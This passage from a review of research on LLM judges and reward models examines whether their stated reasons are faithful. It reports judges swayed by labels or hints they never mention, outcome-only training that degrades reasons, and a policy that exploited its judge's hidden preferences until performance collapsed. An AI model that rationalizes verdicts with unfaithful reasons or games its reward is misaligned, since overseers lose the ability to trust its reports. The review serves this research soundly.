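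Those values are hard to believe because they imply cosines of about −0.5 to −0.6, which would make two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries less alike than two texts on unrelated subjects. They may come from a different calculation, such as the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. Elsewhere in the paper, the same measure gives much more plausible values, between 0.08 and 0.28.

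A second measure, of whether the explanation leaned toward the wording of the favored label, has a similar problem. An explanation scores 1 if it is closer to a description of that label and 0 if it is closer to a description of the other. The highest average for any judge was about 0.43, so most explanations were closer to the label that was not favored. Comparing explanations under a fixed verdict is a good idea, but these results add little to the sceptic's case.

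### Judges that had to choose first

The evidence has a more basic limitation. In both papers by Marioriyad and colleagues, the prompt required the judge to give the number of the better response and then a brief reason. The judge therefore named its choice before writing the reason, so the reason could not have produced the choice. *The Judge Who Never Admits* calls these after-the-fact explanations chain of thought, a term that normally means reasoning written before the answer.

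The basic prompt in *Faithful or Fabricated?* also asks for a verdict first and then two to four sentences of explanation. *The human-authorship halo* notes that its models also chose before explaining, and it warns against reading the explanations as a map of the models' internal process.

These experiments are therefore strong evidence against trusting explanations that a judge writes after its verdict, including any short summary that a reward model writes for a reviewer after choosing. They are much weaker evidence about the reasoning trace of a generative reward model, because the trace comes before the verdict and can influence it.

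The judges in the label-swapping experiments are also fairly old, and none except possibly Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason before it answers, was trained to work through a comparison at length before choosing. Surface features affect newer models too. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, GPT-5.5 gave full answers a preference score of 66.6 without visible citations and 98.2 with them. Here the stated reasons did tend to mention the citations, describing the answers that had them as better supported or easier to verify. Citations are a more respectable reason to give than an author's age, which may explain some of the difference.

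### Fixing the evidence before scoring

If judges choose first and explain later, one remedy is to reverse the order. Tapwal and colleagues tested a three-step procedure that they call Proof-Before-Preference. First, the judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, quoting the passages that support each note, and may not give a verdict. Once the notes are locked, the judge uses only them to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion. Finally, the total scores determine the verdict, which the judge justifies in one sentence that refers to the notes.

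They compared this with a prompt that names the same four criteria but doesn't lock any evidence. The paper describes that prompt as requiring notes and scores before the verdict, but the printed version asks for the verdict first and then an explanation. So the comparison may be mainly between judges that wrote something before choosing and judges that didn't.

With the criteria alone, Mistral-7B called 710 of 1,000 pairs a tie when they were unlabeled. When they were labeled, it called only 76 a tie and chose the summary labeled as an LLM's 920 times. With the evidence fixed first, it called 824 pairs a tie without labels and 825 with them. When the researchers reversed the labels and then corrected them, judges changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts under the other two prompts, but between 5% and 22% with the evidence fixed first.

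Most of this stability comes from judges continuing to call a tie. Across the five models, evidence-first judges declared a tie on 82% to 94% of the unlabeled pairs. The pairs were paraphrases of equal quality, so a tie was correct, but a judge that called every pair a tie would have scored perfectly. The results don't show whether the procedure also resists labels when one answer is better, which is the normal situation for a reward model.

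Locking the notes also can't stop a label from affecting what the judge writes in them, since the judge sees the labels while writing. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) examined judges that assess an AI agent by inspecting the record of its actions. After being told what to expect, a judge could cite the same evidence as before but interpret it less favorably to fit the suggestion. Evidence-first judging makes it harder to invent support for a choice already made, but bias can still enter when the judge interprets the evidence.

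### Whether an unmentioned cue proves unfaithfulness

The logic of the label-swapping experiments comes from research on how models answer questions. In the standard test, a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint, for example that a Stanford professor favors option C. If the model switches to C and its chain of thought doesn't mention the professor, the chain of thought counts as unfaithful. In this test the reasoning does come before the answer, so the result is more directly relevant to reasoning traces.

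Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reproduced the usual result with three small models. At least 80% of the chains of thought that followed a hint failed the test. However, they argue that the test doesn't distinguish unfaithfulness from incompleteness. A model's computation is spread across many layers and involves many factors at once, so any readable account has to leave most of them out. A chain of thought could omit the hint and still accurately describe other factors that mattered.

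Part of their evidence comes from repeated sampling. If many chains of thought omit the hint only for lack of space, some of the model's other attempts at the same question should mention it. Their measure, faithful@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts does. When $c$ of the $n$ attempts that followed the hint mention it,

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

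For the professor hint, this reached almost 90% at $k = 16$ for one model and stayed below 50% for the other two. It barely rose for any of the three when the hint was hidden in the question's metadata or in a pattern of marked answers.

A model can have a high faithful@k even if it rarely mentions the hint. Suppose 4 of 32 attempts mention it. Someone who reads one trace then has a 12.5% chance of seeing a mention, but the chance that at least one of 16 attempts contains one is about 95%. Zaman and Srivastava reply that luck alone does not explain why the curves differ between hints, but a very low chance of a mention on each attempt would also produce a flat curve. The model they used to detect mentions was also unreliable, since only 36% of the mentions it reported were real and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated some of their other tests on chains of thought that contained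 no hint words and reached the same conclusions.

Their best evidence concerns how the hint affects the answer. It could do so directly, with the chain of thought as a bystander, or it could change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. To separate the two routes, they mixed and matched questions and reasoning. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given the original question and the reasoning it produced, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the reasoning written in response to it. Then

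$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 10%. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 30%, while keeping the original question but using the reasoning produced with the hint raises it to 45%. The direct effect is 20 points and the indirect effect is 35, so much of the hint's influence comes through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the professor. In the actual experiment, the indirect effect of the professor hint was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, though it was sometimes larger than the direct effect and sometimes smaller. Results were mixed for Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason, and when the hint was in the metadata, its reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

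This is a good reply to the claim that such reasoning is only decoration, but it is less reassuring to someone deciding whether to trust an answer. If the professor's opinion led the model to write a one-sided argument for C, and that argument led it to choose C, the text contains a real cause of the answer. But it leaves out the professor's opinion, without which the model would have argued for something else. Whether to call that text faithful depends on how far back an explanation has to go. Similarly, if a date label led a reward model to praise an answer's modern style, the trace would still mislead an engineer looking for the source of the bias.

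The argument also doesn't work as a defense of the reasons given in the label-swapping experiments. Those judges chose before they wrote their reasons, so the label could not have influenced the verdict through them. At most, the reasons might accurately describe other qualities that the judge had weighed. That is hard to maintain for pairs whose verdict flipped when the labels were swapped, because those qualities were the same in both arrangements and were not enough to settle the choice.

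### Judges trained to reason

The most relevant evidence would come from models that reason at length before judging. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, with DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family that was not. They added a false statement that 90% of people preferred the worse answer. On four sets of 100 pairs with human preference labels, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by 13 to 36 percentage points and DeepSeek-V3's by 19 to 45. Reasoning seems to have helped, but R1's accuracy on one set still fell from 73% to 37%.

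In one example from Wang and colleagues, the trace explicitly discusses the majority. It begins with the observation that two answers contain the same facts. The 90% figure comes next, followed by the inference that something must have been missed and the conclusion that the majority's choice offers more context. A reader could see where the judgment went wrong from the full trace, but not from the final reason alone, which was that the winner was more comprehensive and better supported. Wang and colleagues chose such examples as illustrations and did not count how often the traces mentioned the cue.

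The gap between a full trace and a short final reason appears to be common. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave 12 reasoning models questions with hints and searched their reasoning and final answers for references to the hint. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The models were answering questions, not judging answers, and a reference to a hint doesn't prove that the hint had any influence. Still, the results suggest that the zero rates in *The Silent Judge* may be due in large part to the short format of the reasons. They also give developers a reason to keep the full trace when passing a critique to someone else.

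Jayarao and colleagues gave their Qwen3 judge a similar majority test, and about 8% of its verdicts changed even with thinking enabled. They did not examine whether the traces for those verdicts mentioned the majority.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a cue acknowledgment rate for a reward model trained to reason before its verdict, such as RM-R1 or the model in *Reward Reasoning Model*. A useful test would count mentions only where the label had changed the verdict. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) comes close in its study of preference cues, which includes a response only if the model took a position with the cue and none without it. The rates it measured also depended on which model read the traces. A second grader, GPT-5.6-Luna, reported more open commitment to the cue for every model tested.

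Such a test would still cover only the labels that researchers thought to add, while a reward model in use is more likely to respond to features already in the answers. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated way to look for such features. Language models propose factors that might matter, and the system varies each one in the input to check whether the decisions change and whether the reasoning cites that factor as a justification. The method could find biases in reward models that the developers had not mentioned and that do not appear in the traces.

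## The view that reasons must be checked, not assumed

In 2026 several research groups argued that developers should check a reward model's reasons before believing or dismissing them. Because a model can reach the correct verdict for bad reasons, these groups held that a trace deserves trust only after someone has compared its reasons with good ones.

*Judging the Justification* gives an example in which Qwen3-8B compares two answers to the question of how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 trillion meters. Answer A correctly gives 6.62 hours, while Answer B gives about five minutes because it divides by 3,600 where it should multiply. Qwen3-8B chose A in two separate judgments, and outcome-only training would reward both equally. However, only one of them identified the conversion error. The other called five minutes "factually correct" and preferred A for using the usual rounded speed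 of light.

Correct verdicts with bad reasons are common because there are only two verdicts to choose from. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, contrast this with mathematics, where a wrong method rarely produces the right number. They compared models' critiques with experts' critiques on HelpSteer3, a collection of preferences for which experts also wrote their reasons. The critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44% of those from a small version of RM-R1. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques, so a correct verdict is slight evidence that the reasons are good.

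Guessing alone could produce numbers like these. If a judge finds the real difference between the answers in half of all pairs and flips a coin for the rest, it will be right 75% of the time, which is close to what many models score on HelpSteer3. A third of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses.

### Counting the reasons a judge finds

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, with the Qwen team at Alibaba, 2026) proposes measuring rationale consistency, the share of human reasons that a judge also gives. The researchers built their benchmark from 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs. They used GPT-5 to split the experts' comments on each pair into separate items, keeping specific faults and dropping vague or contradictory remarks. They kept pairs with three to seven items, with an average of 4.37. They read 93 of the lists and found that the items matched what the experts had written.

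The judge under test lists its reasons in order of importance and then gives a verdict. Another language model compares the two lists. It gives each pairing of a human reason $i$ with a judge's reason $j$ a score $s_{ij}$, from 0 if the point is missing, contradicted or too vague, to 1 if the judge makes the same point with the same evidence. The total for a pair of answers is

$$S = \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j) \in \pi} s_{ij}$$

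where $\pi$ is a set of pairings that uses each reason at most once. This rule prevents a judge from writing one broad reason, such as "A ignores the instructions", and getting credit for it against three human items. Rationale consistency is the average share of the human list that the judge recovers over $N$ pairs, where $H_k$ is the human list for pair $k$:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{|H_k|}$$

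One pair of answers shows that two judges can agree on the verdict but get very different scores. A user wants ads of at most 100 characters for something called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress. The human list has four items. Answer A never names Tips, uses hashtags, and exceeds the limit, while answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. The experts and OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o3-mini all preferred B.

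The reasons o3 gave included A's length, A's missing product name, and B's missing message. It recovered three of the four items, for a score of 0.75. The reasons o3-mini gave were that B labels its ads as under 100 characters, uses emoji, and separates the options clearly. It recovered none of the four, apparently because it accepted B's label and never counted A's characters. Revising A on this advice would add a label and some emoji but leave the ads too long and without the product name.

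Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best scored only about 0.4. Across the whole benchmark, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was also nearly as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but did much worse on reasons.

A score of 0.4 looks worse than it is. Each judge could list only five reasons, so it could never fully match a human list of six or seven. The human lists also pool the comments of several experts, and one expert working alone would probably miss some of the others' points. Without a score for human judges, it is hard to know how much room for improvement remains, so the measure is more useful for comparing models.

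The measure also does not penalize invented faults. It counts only the human reasons that the judge recovers, so a judge that gives three matching reasons and two invented faults scores the same as one that gives the same three reasons and two real faults. It also includes pairs with wrong verdicts, so the accuracy of the verdicts affects the score. *EnGRICH* avoids this by comparing critiques only on pairs that every model judged correctly. Finally, the measure covers only the list of reasons, so a model such as o3 could score low because it summarized good private reasoning badly.

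The comparison step seems reliable. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced a Qwen model for the matching, the scores barely changed ($R^2 = 0.983$). Models also ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing pairs with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85).

### Right verdict, wrong reason

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test of whether the judge names the main reason. Each pair of answers has a reference explanation. Gemini 3 Pro extracts the decisive difference between the answers from it, then checks whether the judge's explanation identifies that difference. An explanation fails if it only remarks vaguely that one answer is more detailed, or if it complains about tone when the real problem was a calculation error.

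Let $c_i$ be 1 if the verdict on pair $i$ is correct and 0 if not, and let $v_i$ be 1 if the explanation passes. Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts whose explanations fail, and the fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the explanation are right:

$$\text{spurious correctness} = \frac{\sum_i c_i (1 - v_i)}{\sum_i c_i} \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i c_i v_i$$

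Fidelity therefore equals accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness). The name is a little misleading because the score measures agreement with a reference, not whether the explanation is faithful.

The results on HelpSteer3, as percentages, spread the models out far more than accuracy does:

| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9 | 12.5 | 69.9 |
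| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 67.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no thinking | 75.9 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5 | 29.5 | 54.0 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | 75.1 | 32.9 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 30.6 |

Lai and colleagues conclude that thinking before the verdict reduces spurious correctness. That holds for GPT-5, Claude and a small Qwen3 model, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with thinking on all three benchmarks they used.

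The most important comparison is between the last two rows. RRM-32B is the larger model from *Reward Reasoning Model*, and Qwen3-14B is a general model with no special training as a judge. The two are almost equally accurate, but 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with the wrong reason, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's.

These figures also give some indication of how RRM-32B chooses. Excluding the pairs on which each model got both the verdict and the main reason right, Qwen3-14B chose correctly on 53% of its remaining pairs, close to chance, while RRM-32B chose correctly on 64%. Something other than the reference reason was helping RRM-32B. It may have found valid reasons that the reference omitted, or it may have relied on surface features that better answers tend to have.

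Lai and colleagues then used each model as the judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy under the same settings. The policy earned +1 when the judge preferred its answer to a reference answer and −1 otherwise. Its reward rose steadily in both runs, but its average score on outside benchmarks kept improving only with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B. Excessively long answers are unlikely to explain the collapse, because answers much longer than the reference automatically earned −1.

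Lai and colleagues infer that the policy learned to exploit the features RRM-32B was actually rewarding. The results fit this explanation, but the two judges also differ in size and training, and each was used in only one run. RRM-32B also isn't trained to write a critique after its trace, so if Gemini 3 Pro saw only the text after the trace, RRM-32B could fail the check even when the right reason appeared earlier.

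### What outcome-only training does to reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues found that a reward model's rationale consistency fell from 0.2505 to 0.2108 when they trained it on verdicts alone. On the creative-writing pairs, which were unlike the training data, it fell further, from 0.2385 to 0.1677. The reward for correct verdicts rose about as fast as in a second run that also rewarded good reasons, so a developer watching only that reward would have missed the decline in consistency.

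To find out what had changed, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 label flaws in each listed reason. One-sided praise, which praises one answer without comparing it to the other, rose from 17.76% to 61.97% of the items. Comments on style alone also became more common. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the model often picks a winner first and then praises it. They attribute the decline to training that does little to reward careful checking of evidence.

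The size of the rise matters more than the starting level, which depends heavily on the setup. In *Judging the Justification*, which uses the same flaw labels, only 3.6% of the base judge's reasons were one-sided praise. Its prompt for generating judgments requires an observation about each answer under every criterion, which probably makes one-sided praise less likely.

The wording of critiques fits the same account. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a reward model trained only on outcomes used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, while a model also rewarded for agreeing with human critiques used 4,436. The first model used "comprehensive" and "clear" more often, and the second used "incorrect" and "unusable" more often. Because this compares two trained models, it doesn't show that the first got worse during training.

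The *R-Align* experiments had mixed results. Outcome-only training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. Spurious correctness rose by about nine points on each of the other two benchmarks. For Qwen3-8B, it fell slightly on HelpSteer3, from 45.8% to 44.6%, and rose by only one or two points on the others. Outcome-only training can make reasons worse, but it doesn't always do so, and nobody has established what determines whether it does.

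### Fidelity and the quality of the trained policy

If good reasons are a sign of a good reward model, they should predict how well the policy it trains performs. Lai and colleagues compared each reward model's fidelity and accuracy scores with its policy's average performance over eight benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, the correlation with policy performance was 0.947 for fidelity and 0.366 for accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlations were 0.924 for fidelity and 0.382 for accuracy on RewardBench2, and 0.963 and 0.220 on PPE-Preference.

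These correlations rest on only seven reward models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, four versions of those two that Lai and colleagues trained, and RRM-32B. RRM-32B has a big effect on the result because its accuracy is ordinary, but its fidelity is the lowest and the policy trained with it collapsed. Without it, the paper's averages give correlations of about 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy on HelpSteer3, 0.81 and 0.66 on RewardBench2, and 0.92 and 0.65 on PPE-Preference. Fidelity is still the better predictor on all three, but with six related models, gaps of that size could easily be due to chance.

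In smaller comparisons, higher fidelity did not always go with a better policy. Outcome-only training lowered Qwen3-14B's fidelity on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the policy trained with the resulting model averaged 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 obtained with the original model. With Qwen3-8B, fidelity rose slightly and the policy got slightly worse. These differences are too small to be strong evidence against the correlation. The best evidence for checking reasons is still the collapse with RRM-32B, because the model's accuracy did not predict it.

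### Several good reasons for one verdict

Two people can prefer the same answer for different reasons and both be right, so a judge loses credit when it gives a valid reason that the reference lacks. In natural language inference, people decide whether one sentence follows from another. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that people gave very different explanations for the same label on about 13% of items. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that a shared type of reasoning predicts a shared label better than the reverse. Preferences between long answers leave more room for different reasons, so the problem may well be larger there.

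In one example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the task was to list the moves of an invented video game character. The human experts faulted answer B for misnaming the setting, formatting its lists inconsistently, and leaving out a section. After outcome-only training, the reward model's reasons included B's misspelling of the character's name. That error is real, but the experts didn't list it, and the model's reasons scored zero overall. Some of the measured decline in reasons could therefore be a shift toward true faults that the experts didn't mention, although the large rise in one-sided praise suggests that most of it is not.

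Lai and colleagues accept that strict matching could penalize valid alternative reasons. They argue that this matters little in practice because strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely fail the check, which suggests that the reasons for most preferences are fairly objective. But the models might also agree because they were trained on similar data and tend to pick out similar features.

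Together, the two measures suggest a more limited version of this reply. On HelpSteer3, the strongest models give the main reason for roughly nine in ten of their correct verdicts, but the best of them recover only about 40% of the separate human reasons. Their reasons seem to match people's on what matters most and differ on the rest. If so, failing to give the main reason is a more serious sign of a bad judge than a low rationale consistency score.

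Another response is to check reasons without a reference. *Judging the Justification* checks whether each claim is true of the answers, whether the claims cover the important differences, and whether they support the verdict, then uses the results for training. To test these checks, the researchers deliberately damaged judgments. The combined score from the checks fell noticeably in 89.5% of cases when the researchers added invented evidence, but in only 67.4% when they removed important reasons. An omission is harder to catch because the checker has to work out what the judge should have said.

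Human reasons can help check a model's reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues labeled 49 critiques by hand as correct or flawed. When Gemini 2.5 Pro assessed the critiques directly, it matched 36 labels. When it compared them with human critiques, the best version of the method matched 46. The sample is small, but the result suggests that an incomplete list of human reasons is better than none.

### Gemini 3 Pro as author, grader and top scorer

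The *R-Align* benchmark depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro. For HelpSteer3, the model combined the experts' comments into a single reference explanation. RewardBench2 and PPE-Preference have no written reasons, so Gemini 3 Pro received the winning answer and wrote a justification for it. It was instructed to cite minor factors such as tone or formatting if it found no important difference, so some of the references may themselves be rationalizations. Gemini 3 Pro then graded every model's reasons, including its own, and had the lowest spurious correctness on all three benchmarks, at 5.6%, 1.7% and 1.6%.

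To validate Gemini 3 Pro's grading, Lai and colleagues had people assess Qwen3-14B's reasons for 53 correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. Gemini 3 Pro's grades matched the human grades with an F1 score of 0.9044. F1 combines the share of the grader's approvals that people agreed with and the share of people's approvals that the grader also gave. If people approved about 60% of the reasons, as Gemini 3 Pro did for this model on the full benchmark, a grader that approved everything would have scored about 0.75. The agreement is good, but the baseline is high and the sample is small.

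The check also doesn't cover the two most doubtful points, which are whether the references are right and whether Gemini 3 Pro grades its own reasons too generously. Gemini 3 Pro's first place therefore means little. The scores of GPT-5 and Claude are harder to dismiss because neither model helped write the references or grade the reasons. Gemini 3 Pro isn't grading itself in the comparison between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B either, although a poor reference could still lower either model's score.

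Rationale consistency has a milder form of the same problem, because GPT-5, one of the top scorers, also split the human comments into items. It was instructed to add nothing the experts had not written, which left much less room for bias toward its own way of judging.

### Sound reasons that did not decide the verdict

A perfect match with human reasons would show that the judge's reasons are sound, but not that they are faithful to how it made its choice. In the ads example, o3 could have preferred B for its bold headings and still scored 0.75.

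Wang, Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe their measure as a test of the model's reasoning process, and they call a correct verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals during training. Their experiments don't test whether a model is pretending or what caused its verdict. *Judging the Justification* is more careful and lists as a limitation that good rationales don't establish how the model decided.

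Bad reasons can be evidence that a trace is unfaithful. If a model's verdicts are right much more often than chance but its stated reasons don't support them, something it didn't state is probably guiding the verdicts. RRM-32B's 64% may be an example, unless the references omit its good reasons.

*Judging the Justification* gives more direct evidence that some reasons don't come from the answers they describe. The researchers edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important fact about it, then had the judge assess the pair again. Before any training on reasons, a judge based on Llama-3.1-8B repeated a claim that was no longer true in 34.0% of cases, and one based on Qwen3-8B did so in 30.5%.

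## The view that a trace need only be useful to its reader

Someone who wants to fix an answer may not need to know how the reward model judged it. A real flaw, such as the subtraction error in the train example, is worth correcting whatever caused the verdict. On this view, text meant to improve an answer should be tested by whether the reader can check the stated flaw and repair it, rather than by its faithfulness.

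### Checking a flaw without knowing its source

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes this argument about people who take advice from AI systems. It holds that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the recommendation, and it calls faithfulness "largely irrelevant" by comparison. In its main example, an AI system reports that there is a way through a maze and highlights a path. Finding the path may take a long search, but anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall, however the system found it. This check can confirm that there is a way through but can't rule one out, because another path may work even if the highlighted one crosses a wall.

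In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) relied on the same asymmetry when they trained models at OpenAI to criticize answers. In one of their tasks, a model must choose true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that every clause holds. A critique names one clause that fails, and a reader can check that clause in seconds.

The argument gives much less support to the verdict. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits and ask which is nearest. A path to one exit is no longer enough, because the person would need to see the shortest path to each. Comparing two answers is similar. Confirming an error in answer B shows that B needs repair, but answer A could contain a worse error.

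### From critique-and-revise to CriticGen

Much of the research on refinement assumes this view without arguing for it. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes Anthropic's method for training a harmless assistant. A model answered a provocative prompt, criticized its answer under a written principle, and revised it. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the revisions. They found that the critiques in samples from their largest model were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers.

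That could mean a critique needn't be accurate to help. It could also mean the critiques did very little, because large models revised about as well without them. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, a benefit that depends on faithfulness.

Later work judged critiques by their results. *RealCritic* (2025) is a benchmark that grades a critique by the correction it leads to. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, made the result the training reward. For each critique $c$ of an original answer $y_0$, a model writes $M$ revisions, $y_1$ to $y_M$, and a judge compares each with the original:

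$$\text{utility}(c) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} s(y_j, y_0)$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. The judge compared each of five revisions with the original in both orders, making ten comparisons. If the revisions win six, tie two and lose two, the critique earns 0.7, regardless of why the critic wrote what it did.

This measure can give a critique credit it doesn't deserve, since a capable model may improve an answer while ignoring the advice. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, therefore have a judge look at the answer, critique and revision together and check whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser acted on it, and whether that aspect of the answer improved. They also found that larger critics wrote critiques that scored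 better when judged on their own but led to little extra improvement. Larger revisers got more out of the same critique, so a critique's usefulness may depend on which model reads it.

*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses a single rubric to judge and revise answers. One model reads a question and an answer and writes roughly eight criteria for that answer, describing what each score from 0 to 5 would mean. A second model takes one criterion at a time and writes a score, a reason for it, a suggested edit and a rewritten answer. One sample suggestion is to add a step, before the conclusion, that applies the rule that a quantity can't be negative. GPT-5 wrote the training examples, and the researchers kept only those whose scores matched the scores Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave independently.

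In this format the score comes before the reason, so the reason can't have produced the score, but it can still guide the rewrite that follows. In a test with a four-billion-parameter model, the full format improved 73.5% of answers, while a version trained to write only the rewrite improved 62.4%. Leaving out only the reason reduced the full format's rate to 60.5%, and leaving out only the suggestion reduced it to 61.6%, so the reason and the suggestion seem to help only when used together.

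The main results are less impressive when compared with those of untrained models. CriticGen built on Qwen2.5-7B improved 73.2% of answers and made 6.7% worse. Given the same criteria, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B improved 69.5% and made 10.8% worse, and the untrained Ministral-3-14B improved 73.8%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from asking a capable model to revise under a specific criterion. GPT-5 also graded the rewrites, each only on the criterion that prompted it, so a rewrite could count as an improvement while making the answer worse in some other way.

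### Five ways to use a critique

The simplest procedure is to put the answer and the critique in the reviser's prompt, ask for one revision, and use that instead of the original. A careful prompt includes an instruction to check the critique before following it. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), the reviser must check whether the answer already contains a suggested improvement before adding it.

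A safer procedure compares the revision with the original and keeps the better one. Saunders and colleagues did this because a reviser can't improve a perfect answer but can damage it. The comparison protects against bad revisions, but the outcome again depends on a verdict. A judge that favors length will keep longer revisions, however good the critique was.

Developers can also train the policy on critique-guided revisions, so that it learns to give the better answer without a critique. *Constitutional AI* trained the model to imitate the revisions, while Kim and colleagues trained it to prefer each selected revision to the original. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of written feedback, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) stress that feedback in a prompt affects one episode, whereas training affects every later interaction. A mistake repeated across the training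 data can therefore recur in many later answers instead of spoiling just one.

The reader can be a person instead. Saunders and colleagues showed people up to eight model-written critiques of a summary and let them adopt, edit or ignore each one. This leaves the checking to people who can also look at the source text.

Finally, a critic can choose which cases people see. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a model labels a large dataset, a critic flags likely mistakes, and people recheck the flagged labels within a fixed budget. On a set of about 50,000 images, random selection flagged 4,866 labels that were already correct, while GPT-4o flagged 2,805 when criticizing its own labels. On about 8,000 pictures of cars, the difference was smaller, 704 against 594. People can recheck these labels without reading any reasons, so this use depends mainly on how accurate the flags are.

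### The arithmetic of refinement

Whether revising helps on average depends on what happens to right answers as well as wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right at the start. Detection, $d$, is the share of wrong answers that the critic flags, and repair, $r$, is the share of those that the revision corrects. False alarm, $f$, is the share of right answers that the critic flags, and breakage, $b$, is the share of those that the revision makes wrong. If the reviser rewrites only the flagged answers, accuracy changes by

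$$\text{gain} = (1-p)\,d\,r - p\,f\,b$$

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, derive the same identity in terms of error rates. Take an invented critic and reviser with $d = 0.8$, $r = 0.5$, $f = 0.2$ and $b = 0.25$. If 60% of answers start out right, the gain is

$$0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.6 \times 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.16 - 0.03 = 0.13$$

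Accuracy rises by 13 points. If 90% of answers start out right, the change is 0.04 − 0.045, so accuracy falls by half a point. The critic and reviser are the same, but there are fewer errors to fix and more right answers to break. The break-even point is when about 89% of answers start out right.

Further rounds of revision don't raise accuracy past this point. If the rates stay constant, accuracy goes from 60% to 73% to 80% and then slowly approaches 89%, while a policy that starts above 89% falls toward it. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives an upper limit from the same kind of model and offers evidence that the rates stay roughly constant.

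*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in models given a second try at grade-school mathematics problems. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, but GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Prompting Llama to look for errors increased the share of wrong answers it corrected from 44.9% to 47.9%, but reduced the share of right answers it kept from 91.7% to 77.7%. Those rates imply a final accuracy of about 69%, below its initial 71.0%.

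False alarms cause much of the harm from self-correction. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, self-correction by five models made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had found a problem that wasn't there. The loss was 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, as the formula would predict.

A critic can sometimes raise fewer false alarms without missing many more errors. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) tested three models with and without text from an earlier round of checking and repair. With that text, the share of correct solutions the models flagged fell by 2.8 to 6.5 points, and the share of faulty ones they detected fell by 0.3 to 1.6 points.

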